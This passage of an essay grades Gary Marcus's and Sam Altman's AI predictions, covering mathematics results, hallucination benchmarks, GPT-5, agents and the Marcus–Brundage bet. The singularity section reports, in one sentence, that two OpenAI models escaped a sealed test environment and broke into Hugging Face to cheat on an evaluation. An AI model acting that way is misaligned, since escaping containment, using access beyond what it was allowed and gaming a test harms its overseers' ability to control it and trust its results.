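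That is true, but a handful of failures by an old model proves just as little about what the technology can do. Fresh versions of each problem are a fairer test, and they gave mixed results. When the names and numbers were changed, the best models of 2024 lost little accuracy on school arithmetic, but o1-preview lost much more on the Putnam problems. Todd was right that Marcus should have tested o1 before drawing conclusions about how close AGI was.

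### The mathematics of October 2026

Marcus wrote in June 2025 that language models "are great" on familiar problems and suspect on anything else, and he approvingly quoted a software engineer who called them decent solvers "of already solved problems". On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, containing solutions to or progress on 372 open problems in mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted 63% of these problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros describe how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

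Nobody had published these answers, so no model could have copied them from its training data. The release therefore refutes the remark about already solved problems. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, did not return to that remark. He wrote the next day that the system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", or merely a clever use of synthetic data and Lean (a program that checks formal proofs) "with no generality whatsoever". He complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the system's failure rate, its architecture, its training or the role of Lean.

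Later reports mostly answered how often the model failed. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on roughly 9% and fully solved about 6%. The 94% failure rate is less damning because mathematicians had not solved these problems either. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. It is still unknown how often the model presents a false proof as correct, because OpenAI released its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten proofs.

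Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for only 42% of the results, so the model was not simply generating guesses until Lean accepted one. Mowshowitz reported in October that the model had received most problems in a single prompt. Neither report shows whether OpenAI used Lean heavily in training.

The best evidence on generality comes from a different OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, and a different subject, theoretical physics. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave it 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. It got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3. Several answers that the graders first marked wrong turned out to be correct, because the model had found mistakes in the human solutions.

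So OpenAI's success extends beyond formal proof. But these physics problems were well defined and had definite answers, which means developers can create and check similar ones for training. Marcus's suggestion that the method might not generalize at all looks wrong, but these results don't refute his older, broader doubt about problems whose answers nobody can easily check.

The costs also count against Marcus. In January 2025 he called test-time compute very expensive and wondered whether OpenAI could ever run o3 at a profit. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result in the October release took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, or very roughly $100 to $1,000. The most famous results can cost far more. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that OpenAI spent at least about $15 million on computing for its September solution to the Navier–Stokes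 problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

### Hallucination in late 2026

Marcus's claim about hallucination has held up better than the others on his list. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures hallucination with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Of the questions a model does not answer correctly, the "hallucination rate" is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. This is different from the share of all its answers that are false. A model with a rate of 59% that got 80 of 100 questions right would give about 12 false answers and decline the other eight.

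*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that same rate, 59%, for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for the earlier Gemini 4 Argon.

These numbers confirm that some of the best models still often make up facts when they don't know the answer. They fit Marcus's explanation less well. If the lack of database-style records were the main cause, models would probably not differ so much unless some of them had acquired something like records. A simpler explanation is that some developers train their models to say "I don't know" more readily than others do. A low rate doesn't show that a model knows the answers, though, since a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. Training a model to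 decline also doesn't give it the missing fact, so Marcus could fairly deny that this is the principled solution he asked for.

### Do the remaining faults block AGI?

Marcus told Newton that AGI would come, "just not soon". He argued that a system with these faults can't be generally intelligent, and in June 2025 he scoffed at the idea that one that fails at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks could "solve physics". Models of this kind still make mistakes in long calculations without tools, but they have since become very good at research-level physics problems, so failure at a simple, tedious task was a poor guide to performance on hard ones.

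The computer scientist Scott Aaronson lost patience with this style of argument in September 2026, three weeks before OpenAI's big release. He called it a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics say they will reconsider when AI does some particular thing, then pick a new thing once it has. He suggested asking whether the past few weeks' news would have looked like the beginning of a singularity to people twenty years earlier. He thought it would have.

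Aaronson did not name Marcus when he made this complaint, and it only partly applies to Marcus. Marcus had already asked about checkable domains in December 2024, when he was discussing o3, so he did not invent the question in October 2026 to explain away the new results. But he had also treated unfamiliar problems as the test that language models fail. When a model solved hundreds of them, he asked how OpenAI had done it and did not say whether he had been wrong.

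Whether the remaining faults matter depends partly on the definition of AGI. A model that often invents facts fails Marcus's reliability requirement, no matter how good it is at mathematics. It could perhaps still meet the economic standard in OpenAI's charter if it used software to catch its errors. That would be hardest in jobs where software can't check the work, and the mathematics and physics results don't cover such jobs.

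## Whose predictions have held up?

Most of Marcus's forecasts for 2025 came true. Altman's main forecast for that year, about AI agents, did not, at least outside programming. But many of Marcus's forecasts were safe, and Altman was right that 2026 would bring systems capable of new insights. Neither man's forecast about the arrival of AGI has reached its deadline.

In the tables below, a forecast is right if the event happened in time and wrong if it didn't. A hedge such as "may" doesn't change the grade, but it makes a miss less serious and a success less impressive.

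### Marcus's list for 2025

At the end of 2024 Marcus published *25 AI Predictions for 2025*. He had high confidence in 17 of the predictions, medium in six and low in two. He contrasted the list with Elon Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. One prediction concerned the Marcus–Brundage tasks, ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had just chosen for a bet on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027.

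| Marcus's forecast for 2025 | His confidence | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will not see artificial general intelligence this year" | High | No system met his definition or the one in OpenAI's charter | Right |
| No single system will solve more than four Marcus–Brundage tasks | High | AI could perhaps do one | Right |
| Profits from AI models will be "modest or nonexistent" | High | OpenAI still made no profit | Right |
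| Agents will be "far from reliable", except possibly in very narrow uses | High | They did badly at most office work and well at programming | Right outside programming |
| Few companies will adopt o3 "at wide scale", because of price and robustness | Medium | OpenAI released a different o3 that used less computing | Too vague |
| Valuations of major AI companies "could well" start to fall | Medium | OpenAI's valuation at least doubled | Wrong |
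| There "could" still be no "GPT-5 level" model | Low | GPT-5 came out and disappointed many users | Right |

Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* gives the tasks the same grade. She thought AI could perhaps pass the reading-comprehension task but not any four of the ten. The o3 forecast is hard to grade because Marcus didn't say how many users would count as "wide scale".

Marcus was most clearly wrong about valuations. By his own figures, investors valued OpenAI at over $150 billion in late 2024 and at between $300 billion and $500 billion by August 2025. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he wrote that people would come to see 2025 as the peak of the bubble. He added that valuations "may go up before they fall", so a rise in the near term would not prove him wrong.

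In the same post Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence forecasts as correct. That score leaves out the eight forecasts he was less sure of, including the one about valuations.

### How safe were they?

In 2025 Marcus asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, to assess his seven predictions for 2024. Marcus had called all seven "pretty much right on the money", though he said o3 might make one an exception. Habryka inverted each prediction, then asked whether the original or the inverse described 2024 better. Marcus had predicted 7 to 10 models at the level of GPT-4, so the inverse was fewer than 7 or more than 10. Habryka counted over 20. Marcus had also predicted modest, lasting adoption by companies, so the inverse was either almost no adoption or exceptionally fast adoption. Habryka thought adoption was obviously fast.

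Habryka gave full credit for two predictions, price wars and the lack of a robust solution to hallucination. He gave partial credit for three and none for the other two, for a total of 3.25 out of 7. One commenter sided with Marcus on almost all of them, pointing out that OpenAI had not released GPT-5 in 2024 and that companies' attempts to use AI do not amount to lasting adoption.

The commenter had a good point about GPT-5. In January 2024, traders on one prediction market put the chance of its release by the end of the year at 76%, so Marcus was going against the consensus when he forecast that it wouldn't appear, or that it would disappoint. But he also forecast no "massive advance". Habryka argued that reasoning models were one, and their later results support him.

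Some of Marcus's 2025 predictions carried little risk. He predicted that hallucinations and copyright lawsuits would continue and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce, and hardly anyone expected otherwise within a year. His forecast of no AGI was a little bolder because Musk and a few others had publicly disagreed, though most researchers had not. His forecasts about valuations and GPT-5 were much riskier, and he got one right and one wrong.

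### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. At the launch, Altman compared GPT-3 to a high-school student and GPT-4o to a college student, and said using GPT-5 was like talking to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". OpenAI called the model a "significant step along the path to AGI", according to the University of Edinburgh's article *GPT-5*.

Marcus wrote in *GPT-5 hot take* that GPT-5 was "obviously not AGI". His longer review, *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*, argued that it was barely better than xAI's Grok 4 and worse on ARC-AGI-2. The model still had trouble with the rules of chess and with the parts of objects in pictures. Marcus also said it was "not a terrible model" and had answered several of his first questions correctly.

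Many users were unhappy too, and more than 4,000 signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o, according to Newport's *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *‘It’s almost tragic’* that Altman admitted OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the release. Within days, Altman also told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", a remark Marcus seized on in *OpenAI’s Waterloo?*.

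This reception made Marcus's low-confidence forecast correct, because he had defined a "GPT-5 level" model as a huge leap "as judged by community consensus". But that consensus partly depends on how surprised people are. OpenAI had released o1 and o3 in the meantime, so people who had used them saw GPT-5 as a small step. By the end of 2025, the total improvement since GPT-4o was large, as GPT-5.2's score on ARC-AGI-1 showed.

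Marcus admitted one serious mistake, which was to think OpenAI would save the name GPT-5 for something truly remarkable. He also read too much into the disappointment over GPT-5 when he took it as confirmation that the field had hit a wall. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued at the time that GPT-5 was not a big step up from GPT-4 but that progress had not stalled. The results of 2026 support that view.

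### Altman's forecasts

| Altman's forecast | Date | What had happened by December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2025 "we may see" agents join the workforce and materially change companies' output | January 2025 | Agents changed programming but little other work in 2025 | Wrong outside programming |
| AGI will "probably" arrive during Trump's term | January 2025 | The term ends in January 2029 | Open |
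| The cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year | February 2025 | It has been falling about 13-fold a year | Right |
| "The takeoff has started" | June 2025 | Altman named no test | Too vague |
| 2026 "will likely" bring systems that can figure out novel insights | June 2025 | AI solved famous open problems in mathematics | Right |
| 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world | June 2025 | The year has not begun | Open |

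The best-known verdict on agents is by the computer scientist Cal Newport, who wrote in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that products such as ChatGPT Agent "fell laughably short" of taking over major parts of people's jobs. In one example, ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu on a property website. Newport made an exception for programming, where agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex could already handle multi-step work. He gave examples but no measurements of companies' output.

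Two studies published in 2026 did measure output, though only for software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al.) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Even 30% is arguably a material change for a software company, but most of the extra activity didn't lead to extra releases, so the amount of code is a poor measure of output. Altman's forecast was about companies in general, and there is no comparable evidence for them from 2025.

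The forecast about novel insights is Altman's best. It was bolder than OpenAI's own published forecast, which Taylor also recorded. The company expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. The proofs of autumn 2026 went far beyond that, so OpenAI's forecast was too cautious. Marcus had been sceptical, asking in his GPT-5 review how AI was going to invent new science when it couldn't "even accurately report existing science". The models of 2026 solved the problems even though they still make up facts.

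Altman's cost forecast was safer because he was extending a trend he had already observed. The 13-fold figure is Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate of how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling.

The robot forecast will be hard to grade even at the end of 2027, because factory robots have done tasks in the real world for decades. If Altman meant humanoid robots that do useful work, they are still far off. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, that no deployed humanoid robot was close to even 1% as productive as a person.

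### The bet with Brundage

Brundage, who had left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years there, expected rapid progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms of his bet with Marcus. If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by then, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he needs a 10/11 chance of winning, or about 91%, to break even. Marcus comes out ahead if his own chance is better than about 9%, so his taking the bet is only weak evidence that he is confident. Both men later promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the result only decides who chooses the charities. The break-even point is still 91% if Brundage would otherwise have given his $20,000 to a charity of his own choice.

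In January 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Miles Brundage a 17% chance of winning his bet with Gary Marcus (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). At that probability, Brundage's expected loss is about $16,000.

The rules favor him more than the odds do. The two men jointly choose judges, who decide whether each task is technically feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task doesn't count as a failure just because nobody has tried it. The tasks should not need ten completely separate systems, but developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree.

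On 2 September 2026 Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". That was a month before OpenAI released its mathematics papers, and the count now looks too low. The evidence is strongest for these four tasks:

- **Master a new video game within hours.** GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 come close to this, although those games are much smaller than commercial ones.
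- **Read a new novel and answer questions about it.** Taylor thought this kind of task was perhaps within reach by the end of 2025.
- **Convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check.** OpenAI's October release included many complete Lean proofs, but only of its own results. The bet's proposed test is 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, with no failures allowed.
- **Make a "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber" scientific discovery with little or no human help.** The proofs of famous open problems are probably difficult enough. The judges would have to decide whether a proof shifts a paradigm, and whether mathematics counts as science here.

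Another four tasks depend mainly on reliability. They are following a new film without inventing anything, writing biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without hallucinations, writing persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. Models can already attempt all four, but they hallucinate often enough that flawless work is doubtful. Software can catch some of the errors, for instance by looking up every case a brief cites.

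The last two tasks are to write Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human involvement. Judging them is partly a matter of taste, and they are probably the tasks on which Brundage's position is weakest. If AI fails at both, it must succeed at all of the other eight for him to win, so one invented detail in an obituary might lose him the bet. The judges have not ruled, and the terms allow them months to decide.

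The bet Marcus offered Musk in 2022 set a lower bar for AI. It listed five tasks for 2029, and Marcus would lose if AI could do three. Four of them reappear in his bet with Brundage: the film, the novel, the code and the proofs. Marcus and Brundage left out the fifth, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because it depends on robotics. Metaculus forecasters expected Marcus to beat Brundage, but they put the chance that AI would do at least three of the original five tasks before 2030 at 96%.

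### Are we "in the singularity"?

Altman said on the Relentless podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, quoted a skeptical analyst, Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, who said that in a real singularity AI would also set its own goals and sustain itself. These models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

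Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, started from the writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 definition of the singularity, in which machines exceed human intelligence and improve themselves too fast for people to predict or control. They objected that a model's weights are fixed once training ends, so the models that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it. A smarter model requires another training run, which people have to start.

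That is true of each model, but it is a weak argument about AI development as a whole. Models could do most of the work of designing their successors even if no model changed its own weights. Riemer and Peter accept that models already generate training data and write code that improves the systems around them. Their argument does show that Altman was using the word loosely, since people still run the process.

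Altman's later statements were more cautious. Marcus quoted a Time interview from the start of September in which Altman said that a year earlier he had not thought "we would be on a short-term trajectory to superintelligence", and added, "Now I think it may happen." But in June 2025, less than three months before the time he was describing, Altman had written that humanity was close to building superintelligence. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless "close" meant a longer time than "short-term".

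In a podcast released on 6 December, Altman again placed the singularity in the future, saying humanity was "on the eve" of it. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reported that Altman could not make a confident prediction about 2029. He was also not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reported that Altman wanted AI companies to agree on common limits to how fast AI can improve itself. Since Altman has given no measurable threshold for the singularity, his statements about its timing are too vague to grade.

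Marcus called the September remark a "whopper" and complained that the interviewer had not checked it against Altman's record, including the PhD comparison at the GPT-5 launch. Marcus himself had written that there would be no AGI in 2026 or 2027. He repeated the prediction for 2027 at a technology summit in Dubai in December 2026, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*, and said that current systems still lack reliability and deep understanding. By his definition, AGI must be at least about as reliable as a person, so he will probably be right unless developers largely solve hallucination within about a year.
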